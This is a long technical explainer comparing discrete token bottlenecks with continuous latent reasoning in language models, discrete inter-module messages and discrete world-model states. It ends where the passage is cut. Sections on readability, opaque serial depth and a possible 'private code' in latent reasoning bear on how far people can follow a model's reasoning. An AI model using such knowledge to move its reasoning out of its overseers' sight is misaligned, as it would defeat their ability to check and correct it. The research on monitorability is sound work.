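# Discrete token bottlenecks and continuous latents in machine reasoning

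## What a token bottleneck removes and what it leaves

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. Tokens are items from a fixed vocabulary and can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Inside the network, everything is represented as vectors, which are lists of often thousands of numbers. The token bottleneck is the reduction of a vector to a single token, which the model has to make before it can take its next step.

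Models that solve hard problems usually write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, so their reasoning passes through the bottleneck repeatedly. Other designs use latent reasoning, which carries the vectors forward without turning them into words. The same choice between a finite set of symbols and a continuous vector arises in the messages that parts of a network pass to each other, the models that agents learn of their surroundings, and the codes that agents invent to cooperate. This choice affects what a system can compute and whether people can follow what it is doing.

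### One step of generation

Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. At each step, the model looks up the embedding of the latest token, a learned vector that represents it. The layers then transform this vector one after another. Each layer contains an attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes only the current position. The vector a layer produces at a position is called a hidden state. The model uses the final layer's hidden state to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and that token's embedding becomes the first layer's next input.

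Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, put the loop into two lines. If h is the last hidden state, e the input embedding, f the stack of layers and C the stored context, then

e(t) ← Decode(h(t−1)), and h(t) = f(e(t); C).

Decode stands for scoring the possible tokens, drawing one and looking up its embedding. A model that reasons in continuous thoughts skips this step and computes h(t) = f(h(t−1); C). The hidden state has the same length as an embedding, so it can take the embedding's place as input, but an ordinary model hasn't been trained on such inputs and needs training to use them.

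### Counting the bits

A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has a raw capacity of 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar comparison, with about 15 bits for a token and 40,960 bits for a vector of 2,560 numbers.

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* divides the information loss into two stages. The model compresses its state into a distribution over tokens, and sampling then discards most of that distribution. In principle, nearly all the loss happens in the second stage. The scoring step maps the state's 4,096 numbers to 100,000 token scores, from which one could usually recover the original vector, apart from its overall scale. Sampling keeps only which token was chosen and discards everything else, including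 how likely the other tokens were.

Both figures are upper limits, and the amount of information carried in practice is far lower. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, froze a language model, placed one adjustable vector in front of its input, and tuned that vector until the model could reproduce a given text from it. For Llama-3.2-1B, the vector had a raw capacity of 32,768 bits, of which they recovered about 2,120, or 6.5 percent. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, they recovered about 4,870 bits. These results overstate what vectors carry in ordinary use, because the experimenters searched for the best vector separately for each text. That search compressed up to 1,568 tokens into one vector, while they put the usual limit for a trained encoder at about ten tokens per vector without loss.

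Tokens also carry less information than their maximum. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of each draw for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672, which is roughly one bit if the logarithm is the natural one. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar long tail, in which the 60 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy add almost nothing to the total. The ratio of 4,000 to 1 is therefore a poor guide to how much more information a vector carries than a token in practice.

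A token can be useful even when it has almost no entropy. Suppose a model's layers have just computed that 17 × 23 is 391. The next token is then nearly certain, so by Shannon's measure it carries almost no information. But writing it makes the product available to the bottom layer of the next step, which could not otherwise access it.

### What attention keeps

Each step of the model can draw on much more than the 17 bits of the previous token. As the model processes a position, every layer stores two vectors, a key and a value, in a memory called the key-value cache, and attention at later positions reads them. In a model with 32 layers and keys and values of 4,096 numbers, each position adds 262,144 numbers to the cache. At 16 bits each, that is about 4.2 million bits of raw capacity, far more than a single hidden state has, let alone a token. Many models store narrower vectors to save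 memory, which lowers this figure.

This path is restricted because it only runs upward through the layers. Attention in a given layer reads what the layer below produced at earlier positions, and nothing higher, as Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) pointed out early on in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*. If a 32-layer model completes an intermediate result at layer 20, layers 21 to 32 can use it at every later position, but layers 1 to 20 never can. Each further inference that builds on it has to happen in a still higher layer. The top layer's output does not enter the cache, so when the chain of inferences reaches the top, it can return to the lower layers only through a token.

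*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) illustrates the effect with a man who takes the day off, picks up his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In earlier experiments on Gemma2-9B, "bank" was still ambiguous in the shallow layers and was resolved to a river bank only in the deep ones. The shallow layers at later positions can't access that result, so a question about finding a cash machine at the bank can trigger the wrong association before the right one becomes available. Newer models rarely fail on this example, but the constraint remains. A model can get around it by writing "river bank" in its chain of thought, because the phrase then enters at layer 1.

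The last hidden state may not be the most valuable thing the bottleneck throws away. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) fed back the state from one block of layers at a time, holding the rest of the model fixed. The best source was the seventh block of eight in one model and the eighth of ten in another. They suggest that the final state has already specialized in predicting the next token, which the next position receives anyway. The differences in loss were small, and each point in the comparison came from a single training run.

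### Serial depth

The bottleneck mainly limits serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent computations the model performs before it emits a token. A transformer also does a lot of work in parallel, but that work doesn't add to serial depth.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make the idea precise by treating the network as a circuit of simple operations, each on at most two numbers. Adding n numbers then takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, because pairs can be added at the same time. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that passes through no interpretable point. For an ordinary model, they count each written token as an interpretable point. They derived upper bounds by hand of 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the largest, both at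 full context length. These are upper bounds because nobody can search every equivalent circuit for a shallower one.

For a standard transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the hidden state, S the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 8,192 tokens, this comes to 32 × (48 + 13 + 17) = 2,496. Doubling the length of the text adds only 32. Writing a thousand tokens of reasoning, by contrast, lets the model perform around 2.5 million operations in sequence, though a word interrupts the sequence every 2,496 steps or so. If the model feeds its hidden state back a thousand times instead, the same 2.5 million operations run with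 no word in between.

This also explains why two claims that seem to conflict are both right. Wang and colleagues, whose full-bandwidth transformer feeds back the hidden state together with the sampled token, say that this adds no asymptotic depth to decoding. Sheffield and colleagues list the same design among those that raise depth the most. Total depth grows with the number of tokens times the number of layers, with or without the feedback. But the feedback adds a continuous path alongside the tokens, so the computation that can run without passing through them extends from one pass through the layers to the whole sequence.

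### State across positions and loops within one

There are two ways to give a model more computation between words, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call horizontal and vertical in *Reasoning Beyond Language*. In the horizontal approach, the model carries latent state from one position in the sequence to the next. A looped transformer adds computation vertically by running the same block of layers several times at one position before it emits a token.

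Looping adds levels to the stack, but information still cannot pass from a later level to an earlier one. If a 32-layer model runs its stack twice, it has 64 levels, and levels 1 to 40 at the next position still cannot use a result that appears at level 40. Mozer and colleagues conclude that looping alone cannot let a model update a running state indefinitely. Feeding a late state back to the bottom of the stack can, because the next update then has the full depth available.

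Carrying state along the sequence doesn't always add much depth either. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, passes a hidden state from position to position, but its updates are linear, so a computer can combine many of them in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues therefore assign it only a moderate increase in depth. An older type of recurrent network, with nonlinear updates, has to process positions one at a time. The table compares the designs in layer steps, leaving out the logarithmic terms.

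| Design | What arrives from the previous position | Longest stretch without a written word |
|---|---|---|
| Text, L layers | One token, plus the cache | L |
| Looped transformer, k passes | One token, plus the cache | k × L |
| Recurrent blocks, T positions | One token, plus each layer's own earlier state | L + T |
| Continuous thoughts, T steps | The full last hidden state, plus the cache | T × L |

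The amount of computation in a "step" therefore varies. According to *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), writing T tokens with an N-layer model takes T × N sequential layer evaluations, while looping a single block T times takes T.

### Four properties that come apart

"Discrete", "narrow", "sampled" and "readable" are separate properties, though arguments about words and vectors often treat them as one because ordinary written reasoning has all four. A medium is discrete if its states come from a finite list of symbols and continuous if they can vary smoothly. Its width is the amount of information it can carry per step. It is sampled if its state is chosen partly by chance, and deterministic if the same computation always gives the same state. It is readable if people can tell what its states mean.

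Discrete symbols can be unreadable. In Abstract Chain-of-Thought, a 2026 method, a model reasons in additional tokens that training never ties to human language. Discrete symbols can also carry a lot of information. Text diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream start from a masked or noisy draft and revise many positions at once, passing a whole sequence of tokens from each round to the next. With 256 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000, each round can pass on up to about 4,250 bits. A continuous channel limited to one 16-bit number would carry slightly less than one token from that vocabulary.

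Randomness is also independent of discreteness. Greedy decoding, in which a language model always takes the most probable token, is discrete and deterministic. The Gumbel-softmax method described below produces random, continuous states.

Google's DiffusionGemma is the most instructive exception, because it uses a wide, continuous medium that people can largely read. Between rounds of revision, it passes on a draft in tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the embeddings of candidate words according to their probabilities. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) limited each blend to the eight most likely tokens and found no loss on coding, mathematics and science tests. Most of the candidates with substantial probability were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. The model's opaque serial depth is 1.1 times that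 of the matching Gemma 4 model if these vectors count as readable, and 28.6 times if they count as opaque. The higher figure assumes 48 rounds, but the model normally stops after 12 to 16.

Sheffield and colleagues still count the vectors as opaque, because pretraining on human material did not fix their meaning. Their rule has the advantage that researchers can apply it before training a model. The experiment is better evidence about this model, but its result may not hold for others. Engels and colleagues attribute the result partly to a design that keeps the vectors close to word embeddings, and they warn that heavy reinforcement learning could change that result.

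### Codebooks, and learning through a discrete choice

Discrete symbols need not be words, or come from people at all. A network can learn its own, using a codebook, a finite list of learned vectors. Quantization replaces each vector the network produces with the nearest entry in the list:

k = argminⱼ ‖z − cⱼ‖, and z becomes c(k).

Here z is the original vector and the c's are the codebook entries. The receiver needs only the index k, which takes 9 bits for a codebook of 512 entries. Chen and colleagues apply this to language models, using an auxiliary network to quantize stretches of written reasoning into new latent tokens.

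The lookup prevents gradient descent from training the layers before it. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each of the network's internal numbers would alter the error, working backward from the output. A small change in z usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the error does not change and the gradient is zero. At the border between two entries, the output jumps and the gradient is undefined.

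The straight-through estimator gets around this by making the hard choice on the forward pass, then copying the gradient across on the backward pass as if that choice had left its input unchanged. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and notes that the estimate is biased. The estimate has the right sign for a single layer of on-off units, but this is no longer guaranteed when the gradient passes through several hidden layers. *MuProp* (2015) describes the method as biased but low in variance and says that it works well in practice, most likely because it closely resembles ordinary backpropagation, although an unbiased estimator clearly beat it on some tasks. The method is still widely used, but it can limit accuracy. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic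 physical neural networks* (2026), test accuracy stayed below roughly 93 percent when the hidden layer used the plain version, but passed 98 percent when the hidden layer used a different estimator and the output layer kept straight-through.

The copied gradient does not reach the chosen codebook entry, so designers commonly add a term to the training objective that pulls the entry toward the vectors it replaces.

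The Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces the hard choice with a soft one. It builds on an exact way of sampling, which *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) sets out step by step. For each option j with probability πⱼ, draw a uniform random number uⱼ between 0 and 1, compute the noise gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ), and choose the option with the largest log πⱼ + gⱼ. All the randomness now sits in the noise, outside the quantities the network has to learn. The remaining obstacle is the choice of the largest, and the method swaps it for a softmax with a temperature τ:

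x = softmax((log π + g) / τ).

Suppose three options have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the uniform random draws are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. Converting the draws to Gumbel noise and adding the log probabilities gives totals of −0.54, −0.11 and −1.94, so the hard method chooses the second option. The soft method returns a blend of 0.36, 0.55 and 0.09 at τ = 1, and 0.01, 0.99 and 0.00 at τ = 0.1. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) explains that the samples become discrete as the temperature approaches zero and uniform as it grows without limit. A low temperature makes the blend resemble a real choice, but it also brings back the flat stretches and sudden jumps that made training difficult, so practitioners often start with a high temperature and lower it gradually.

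Language models that reason in text usually need neither trick. In pretraining, the previous token comes from the training text, so no gradient has to pass through the choice of a token. Reinforcement learning makes the tokens in successful answers more probable, which requires only the probability of each token. Sheffield and colleagues consider this somewhat important. Because gradients never flow back through a written token into the pass that produced it, no training signal adjusts the token directly, by small steps, into a private code for the layers that read it next. Continuous thoughts usually become useful through that kind of signal.

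## Discrete messages between the parts of one network

Many networks consist of parts that exchange information, normally as continuous vectors. In a transformer, the parts are the positions in a sequence. In a graph neural network, they are nodes, each of which may represent an object. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, proposed limiting these messages to a finite set of symbols. They hoped this would improve systematic generalization, the correct handling of new combinations of familiar elements. They took the idea from human language, in which two people with different experiences of cats can still communicate using the shared word "cat". They argued that with a shared set of symbols, the parts of a network would have fewer meanings to learn in common and could reuse familiar symbols in unfamiliar situations.

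### From vector to message

The network cuts the message vector into G segments of equal length. It replaces each segment with the nearest of the L entries in a codebook, joins the chosen entries and passes the result on. All segments and senders share one codebook.

Suppose the message is (0.9, 0.1, −0.2, 1.1), cut into two segments, and the codebook holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The segment (0.9, 0.1) is nearest to the first entry and (−0.2, 1.1) to the second, so the receiver gets (1, 0, 0, 1). Three codes and two segments allow 3² = 9 possible messages, and L codes and G segments allow L^G. With 64 codes and 8 segments, there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible messages, so each carries up to 48 bits. This is slightly less than three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry. Doubling the number of segments raises the limit to 96 bits, while doubling the number of codes raises it only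 to 56.

Training relies on the straight-through estimator and the usual codebook term, plus a second term that pulls each segment toward its chosen code.

Liu and colleagues made only the messages discrete. In the transformer, they quantized the output of attention in the last two layers, then added it to each position's hidden state, which stayed continuous. In an ordinary language model, by contrast, the messages are continuous and the discrete bottleneck is between steps.

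### Scores with and without discrete messages

Liu and colleagues tested the transformer on Sort-of-CLEVR, a set of questions about images of colored shapes. Unary questions are about one object, while binary and ternary questions are about relations among two and three objects, respectively. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Messages | Unary | Binary | Ternary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 97.75 | 76.00 | 57.25 |
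| Discrete, 1 segment | 98.50 | 80.50 | 58.50 |
| Discrete, 8 segments | 98.75 | 88.00 | 62.67 |
| Discrete, 16 segments | 98.00 | 84.00 | 61.33 |

Most of the gain is on questions about relations, where information has to move between positions. But this test has no deliberate shift between training and test images, so it measures ordinary accuracy.

The other experiments do have such a shift. One used a modular recurrent network, made of six small units that exchange information through attention. It learned to add numbers followed by 500 filler tokens and was tested with 1,000. The same kind of network learned to classify handwritten digits at 14 × 14 pixels and was then tested on other resolutions. Discrete messages helped clearly with the addition. They helped moderately with the digits, mostly when the test images differed greatly from the training images.

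The graph networks had to predict how objects would move. In grid worlds, they were trained with five objects and tested with three or two. In a physics simulation of three interacting balls, the size of the balls changed between training and testing. In eight Atari games, the test used a different version of the game and a different starting frame. The score for the games is the share of cases in which the predicted state matched the true next state most closely. Discrete messages had the higher average score in all eight games. The smallest gain was in DoubleDunk, from 0.868 to 0.879, and the largest was in Pong, from 0.144 to 0.297. Liu and colleagues count six of the eight gains as statistically significant, but only five of their p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the one for Boxing is 0.69.

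Few of these shifts test systematic generalization in the strict sense, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts. A longer run of filler is unfamiliar, but it isn't such a combination. Removing objects from a scene comes closer, though it also makes the scene simpler.

The gains held across a wide range of codebook sizes and segment counts. The choice of which vectors to discretize mattered more. In the modular network, discretizing the inputs or the updates to each unit's state also improved performance on addition, but much less than discretizing the messages. In the graph networks, discretizing the separate signals along each edge gave significantly worse and more erratic results than discretizing their sum.

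These comparisons can't show whether the benefit came from discreteness or from reduced capacity, because the baseline was always the full continuous vector. Separating the two would require a continuous message of matched capacity, such as a short vector with added noise. The Sort-of-CLEVR scores suggest that capacity matters, since all three discrete versions use a codebook but their accuracy on binary questions ranges from 80.5 to 88 percent, and the tightest bottleneck isn't the best. The training objective can also matter. In the reinforcement learning experiments of *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), discretizing the latent state brought no gain by itself, and the improvement came from a classification loss that often accompanies discretization.

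### The argument from counting messages

Liu and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect better generalization. Once the codebook and the receiver are fixed, a given message always has the same effect. Its contribution to the average loss can then differ between the training data and new data only because the message occurs more or less often. Hoeffding's inequality limits this difference: over n independent examples, the observed frequency misses the true one by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²). Adding up the chances of failure over all L^G messages gives a bound that holds for every message at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

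gap ≤ α √((G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

Here the gap is the difference between a message's contributions to the expected loss and to the training loss, and α is the largest possible loss.

For continuous messages of m numbers, the proof covers the space with small balls and treats each ball as one message. The term G ln L then becomes m ln(4√(nm)), and the bound gains a second term for how much the loss can vary inside a ball. With n = 10,000 examples, vectors of m = 512 numbers and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.043α for a discrete message with 64 codes and 8 segments, and at least 0.48α for the continuous message.

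This advantage is weaker than it looks, because the bound covers only one message at a time. Liu and colleagues prove another theorem for the loss as a whole, in which 4 × L^G × ln 2 replaces G ln L. In the same example, this theorem limits the gap to about 280,000 times the largest possible loss, which rules out nothing. The corresponding bound for continuous messages is even looser, but neither bound is informative, so comparing them is little help in predicting which network will do better. Both theorems also assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, and most of the experiments deliberately break this assumption.

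The bound limits only the gap between training and test loss, so if discretization raises training loss by more than it narrows the gap, test loss rises. *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes the best bottleneck as the tightest one that still allows training error to reach its minimum.

In practice, the condition of equal training loss often seems to fail. Under that condition, the bound favors a single segment on Sort-of-CLEVR, but that version had the lowest accuracy of the three discrete ones on relational questions. *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023) reports that a discrete channel between vision networks was far less accurate than a continuous one and showed no sign of better generalization, probably because the error gradient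 could not pass through it. In a grid-world navigation task in *Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning* (2025), discrete states did better after 3,000 or 10,000 training samples, but continuous states did better once there was enough data. This would be expected if discretization reduces the generalization gap at the expense of precision, since the gap shrinks with more data but the loss of precision remains.

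### A bottleneck that varies with the input

The 2022 work tries to ease this trade-off by letting the network choose how tight the bottleneck is for each message. The network has a pool of quantizers, each with its own codebook, number of codes (L) and number of segments (G). It computes a query from the message vector, compares it with a learned key for each quantizer, and selects one using Gumbel-softmax. A penalty proportional to G ln L discourages the network from choosing more capacity than it needs. In a hierarchical version, the quantizers form a chain from many segments to few, and the network selects the output of one stage.

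Liu and colleagues tested both versions on the grid-world shapes and seven Atari games. The table shows the Atari scores beside the 2021 results, but scores are comparable only within the same year.

| Game | 2021: continuous | 2021: fixed | 2022: continuous | 2022: fixed | 2022: adaptive | 2022: hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.199 | 0.288 | 0.130 | 0.152 | 0.170 | 0.177 |
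| BankHeist | 0.822 | 0.846 | 0.397 | 0.371 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Berzerk | 0.608 | 0.623 | 0.436 | 0.584 | 0.630 | 0.580 |
| Boxing | 0.923 | 0.950 | 0.873 | 0.908 | 0.929 | 0.957 |
| MsPacman | 0.201 | 0.233 | 0.152 | 0.135 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| Pong | 0.144 | 0.297 | 0.169 | 0.201 | 0.205 | 0.225 |
| SpaceInvaders | 0.046 | 0.082 | 0.138 | 0.199 | 0.258 | 0.232 |

These results partly replicate the 2021 result. Fixed discrete messages again beat continuous ones in five games, but they did worse in BankHeist and MsPacman and about the same on the shapes (0.672 against 0.674). Many of the differences are within the margins of error.

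Liu and colleagues report that the adaptive method beats the fixed one on seven of the eight tasks, counting the better of two adaptive versions on each task. Either version alone wins on six. The fixed method is already discrete, so discreteness can't explain the gains over it, which suggests that they come from capacity and how the network allocates it. Adding an unquantized option to the pool also improved results on some tasks, which suggests that some messages were better left continuous.

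The network used tighter bottlenecks in the games where it scored worst. Liu and colleagues suggest that harder tasks may need stronger regularization, or that training may have converged on bottlenecks that were too tight. The second explanation seems to fit MsPacman better, since both adaptive versions scored about a third as much as the continuous network in that game. Liu and colleagues measured a game's difficulty by the network's own score, so a bottleneck that was too tight would itself make the game look hard.

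They ran two further tests with messages between cooperating agents. The fixed baseline had one segment with 16 possible codes (4 bits), while the adaptive pool offered up to four segments with 256 possible codes each (32 bits in total). Both adaptive versions beat the baseline on a navigation task, but only the hierarchical one beat it in a game of escaping from ghosts. In either task, the baseline may have lost only because 4 bits were too few.

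### Choosing what to update

Träuble, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck*, used discrete codes for a different purpose, to stop a network from losing old knowledge as it learns something new. Their network starts with a frozen, pretrained image encoder. Fixed random projections turn the encoder's output into 256 short vectors, and the network matches each vector to the nearest of 4,096 keys in that vector's own codebook. Each key is paired with a value, a vector of ten numbers. The network averages the values of the 256 matched keys and converts the result into class probabilities. Training on an image changes only those values, so learning a new class leaves the old values unchanged if its images match different keys.

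Träuble and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. They presented two classes at a time for 2,000 passes and never returned to earlier ones. Final accuracy was 77.3 percent, compared with 71 percent for an earlier method with the same encoder. A stronger encoder raised it to 91.3 percent. Training on the classes in sequence left the network about as accurate as training on all ten mixed together.

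Reduced capacity can't explain this result. The 256 choices among 4,096 keys carry 3,072 bits, and adding keys or codebooks improved accuracy further. *Efficient Continual Learning for Small Language Models with a Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (2024) also found higher accuracy with more pairs. With 256 or fewer keys per codebook, different classes shared more keys, and learning the classes in sequence began to reduce accuracy. The benefit comes from the discrete choice of which values to update. However, Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that the bottleneck slightly lowers accuracy, and a simple linear classifier may do better when all the classes are available at once.

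Their theoretical argument, unlike the 2021 one, covers a shift in the inputs. If the shift leaves every input in the region around its key, the selected values stay the same and the shift adds no error. A finer codebook carries more information but has smaller regions, so the same shift is more likely to move an input into a different region.

### Removing small errors between steps

Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to a controlled comparison in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*. They trained looped transformers to evaluate networks of linked equations in arithmetic modulo 23, where each loop had to compute the values one level deeper. One version passed continuous hidden states between loops, while another converted every state to discrete symbols after each loop and then back to a vector. Both were trained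 with the same cross-entropy loss on their intermediate results, so the training objective can't explain any difference in their performance.

The models were trained on problems with up to 32 variables and tested on problems with up to 128. The continuous version got gradually worse as the problems grew, while the discrete version did much better on the larger ones. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the decline to noise that builds up in the vectors. Converting a state to the nearest valid symbol removes a small error before the next loop can add to it. Shortening a continuous vector would not do this, so discreteness itself probably explains much of the advantage here. After additional training in correcting deliberately corrupted values, the discrete model solved almost all the problems at every size.

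In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) trained graph networks to imitate textbook algorithms, and the networks generalized across an even larger jump in size. After training on graphs of at most 16 nodes, they scored 100 percent on six tasks with graphs of 1,600 nodes. The same network without discretization did no better than the baselines. Because each node has few possible states and receives exactly one message per step, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could check every transition and guarantee correct results on graphs of any size. To avoid losing precision, they kept numbers such as edge weights in a separate continuous channel.

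In both cases, people supplied the symbols and the correct intermediate steps, whereas Liu and colleagues' networks had to learn their own codes from the task. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed the step-by-step supervision, their networks never reached a perfect validation score even on breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward one layer at a time. The best networks with k states tended to use them to number the first k layers, and failed on nodes farther away.

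## Discrete states in learned world models

A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change when an agent acts in it. A good model lets the agent learn from predicted (or "imagined") futures, so it needs less practice in the real environment. The network uses each predicted state to predict the next, so any weakness in how it encodes states has many chances to cause errors. World models can be supervised at every step with recordings of what actually happened next, whereas Rodionov and Prokhorenkova had to take their step-by-step supervision from textbook algorithms.

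### The state in DreamerV2 and DreamerV3

The best-known world models belong to the Dreamer agents. The first Dreamer used Gaussian states, in which each variable is a number drawn from a bell curve. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) replaced these with categorical variables, each of which takes one value from a fixed list. The resulting agent, DreamerV2, was the first to reach human-level scores on a standard set of 55 Atari games by learning its behavior only inside a separately trained world model.

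DreamerV2's state has two parts. The recurrent state h is a continuous vector that summarizes the past. The stochastic state z consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. A choice among 32 values takes 5 bits, so z carries at most 160 bits, about as much as ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. The network represents z as 1,024 zeros and ones, of which exactly 32 are ones. With x for the image and a for the action, the state develops as follows:

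h(t) = f(h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1)),

z(t) ~ q(z | h(t), x(t)), and ẑ(t) ~ p(z | h(t)).

Here the state is drawn from q, which is computed using the image, and p predicts that state without the image. The model learns from recorded play to reconstruct the image from h and z, to predict the reward and the end of the episode, and to bring p and q into agreement. The last goal uses a penalty, the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Because p is inaccurate early in training, Hafner and colleagues put 80 percent of the penalty's weight on moving p toward q and 20 percent on moving q toward p, which they call KL balancing. The straight-through estimator lets gradients pass through the sampling of z.

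To generate imagined sequences, the model runs for 15 steps without images, drawing each ẑ from p and feeding it back. The part of the agent that chooses actions learns entirely from these sequences. For each game, it learned from 468 billion imagined states, about 10,000 times the number of real inputs.

In Dreamer, only the sampled state z is a discrete bottleneck, because the recurrent state h passes from step to step without rounding. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) describes a DreamerV3 implementation in which h has 512 numbers. At 16 bits per number, h has about 50 times the raw capacity of z. Dreamer is therefore more like the full-bandwidth transformer, which feeds back a hidden state together with a sampled token, than like a model that reasons in text.

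DreamerV3 kept the categorical state. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the algorithm handled more than 150 tasks with one fixed configuration and was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. But when *DreamFormer* (2026) doubled the number of categorical variables to 64 for high-resolution images, training became unstable because the network soon put nearly all of each variable's probability on a single value.

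### Categorical against Gaussian states

Hafner and colleagues also trained DreamerV2 with Gaussian states on the same 55 games. Categorical states scored higher on 42 games, lower on 8, and tied on 5, counting scores within 5 percent of each other as ties. With categorical states, the median score was 1.64 times a professional gamer's, compared with 1.08 times with Gaussian states. On their preferred measure, the average share of the human world record with each game capped at 1, categorical states scored 0.25 and Gaussian states 0.19. Removing KL balancing from the categorical version lowered its score to 0.16, so how the predictions were trained mattered at least as much as the choice of state.

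"Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models" offers four hypotheses for why categorical states did better than Gaussian ones, though the reason is unknown. First, if an enemy is equally likely to turn left or right, a Gaussian has only one peak and may put it in between, while a categorical variable can give each outcome half the probability. Second, categorical variables may suit the abrupt changes in Atari games, such as when the player enters a new room. Third, the sparsity of the latent state z, which has 32 ones among 1,024 entries, might help generalization. Fourth, the straight-through estimator leaves out a term that could otherwise make gradients explode or vanish.

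The argument about split futures is exact only for a single variable, where a mixture of categorical distributions is also categorical. DreamerV2 draws its 32 variables independently given h. Suppose half of the possible futures set two variables to A and A, and the other half set them to B and B. Independent draws then produce a mismatched pair half the time. The model can avoid this by encoding the whole distinction in one variable, but the categorical form doesn't guarantee that it will.

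*Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) proposes a continuous remedy for the same problem. It suggests keeping Gaussian states, for their smoother gradients, and following several in parallel, for instance one for "left" and one for "right". The original comparison does have some support outside Atari. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) found that replacing the discrete state with a Gaussian one reduced a driving agent's final performance.

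### The same information in two forms

Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tried to isolate the cause in small grid worlds. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a code and reconstruct the image from it. One produced dense continuous vectors, another produced sparse continuous vectors, and a third chose entries from a codebook. Each choice was written as a one-hot vector, which is all zeros except for a one at the chosen entry's position. They then froze the autoencoders and trained a world model on each type of code, using a million transitions from random walks.

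To measure accuracy, they ran a fixed policy for 30 steps in the real grid and in each model, and compared the resulting distributions of states. In an empty room, the dense and one-hot models were both nearly perfect. In a room divided by a wall, the continuous models rarely predicted that the agent would get through the gap. In a room with a locked door, they had trouble predicting that the agent would pick up the key or pass through the door. Random walks rarely produce these events, so the training data contained few examples.

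One-hot codes let small world models learn more about their environment than continuous codes did, but the differences disappeared once the models were large enough.

Meyer and colleagues next held the information constant by taking a single codebook autoencoder and passing its choices to a world model either as one-hot vectors or as the codebook entries themselves, which are dense vectors of ordinary numbers. Both versions were discrete and had the same shape, but the one-hot version was far more accurate. This comparison controls for capacity, which the experiments on discrete messages did not, and it shows that discreteness alone isn't enough. The two world models were trained with different losses, but Meyer and colleagues report that changing the loss made little difference to the one-hot model.

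They attribute the advantage to the sparse, binary form of one-hot codes. Sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because the sparse continuous codes also failed at the gap in the wall. Those codes did better in a separate experiment on adaptation, which used no world model. Agents learned to navigate from each type of code while the layout changed every 40,000 steps in the room with the wall and every 100,000 in the room with the door. The table gives the average reward accumulated per layout.

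| Code | Room with wall | Room with locked door |
|---|---|---|
| No separate autoencoder | 28 | 14 |
| Dense continuous | 382 | 866 |
| Sparse continuous | 574 | 1,033 |
| One-hot | 674 | 1,324 |

In the first room, sparse continuous codes improved on dense codes by about two thirds as much as one-hot codes did, and in the second by over a third as much. The codebook autoencoder's reconstructions also degraded less after each layout change. But it was the slowest to learn at first, and the scores exclude that phase because Meyer and colleagues delayed policy learning until all the autoencoders had reached a similar accuracy.

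### Codes that preserve order

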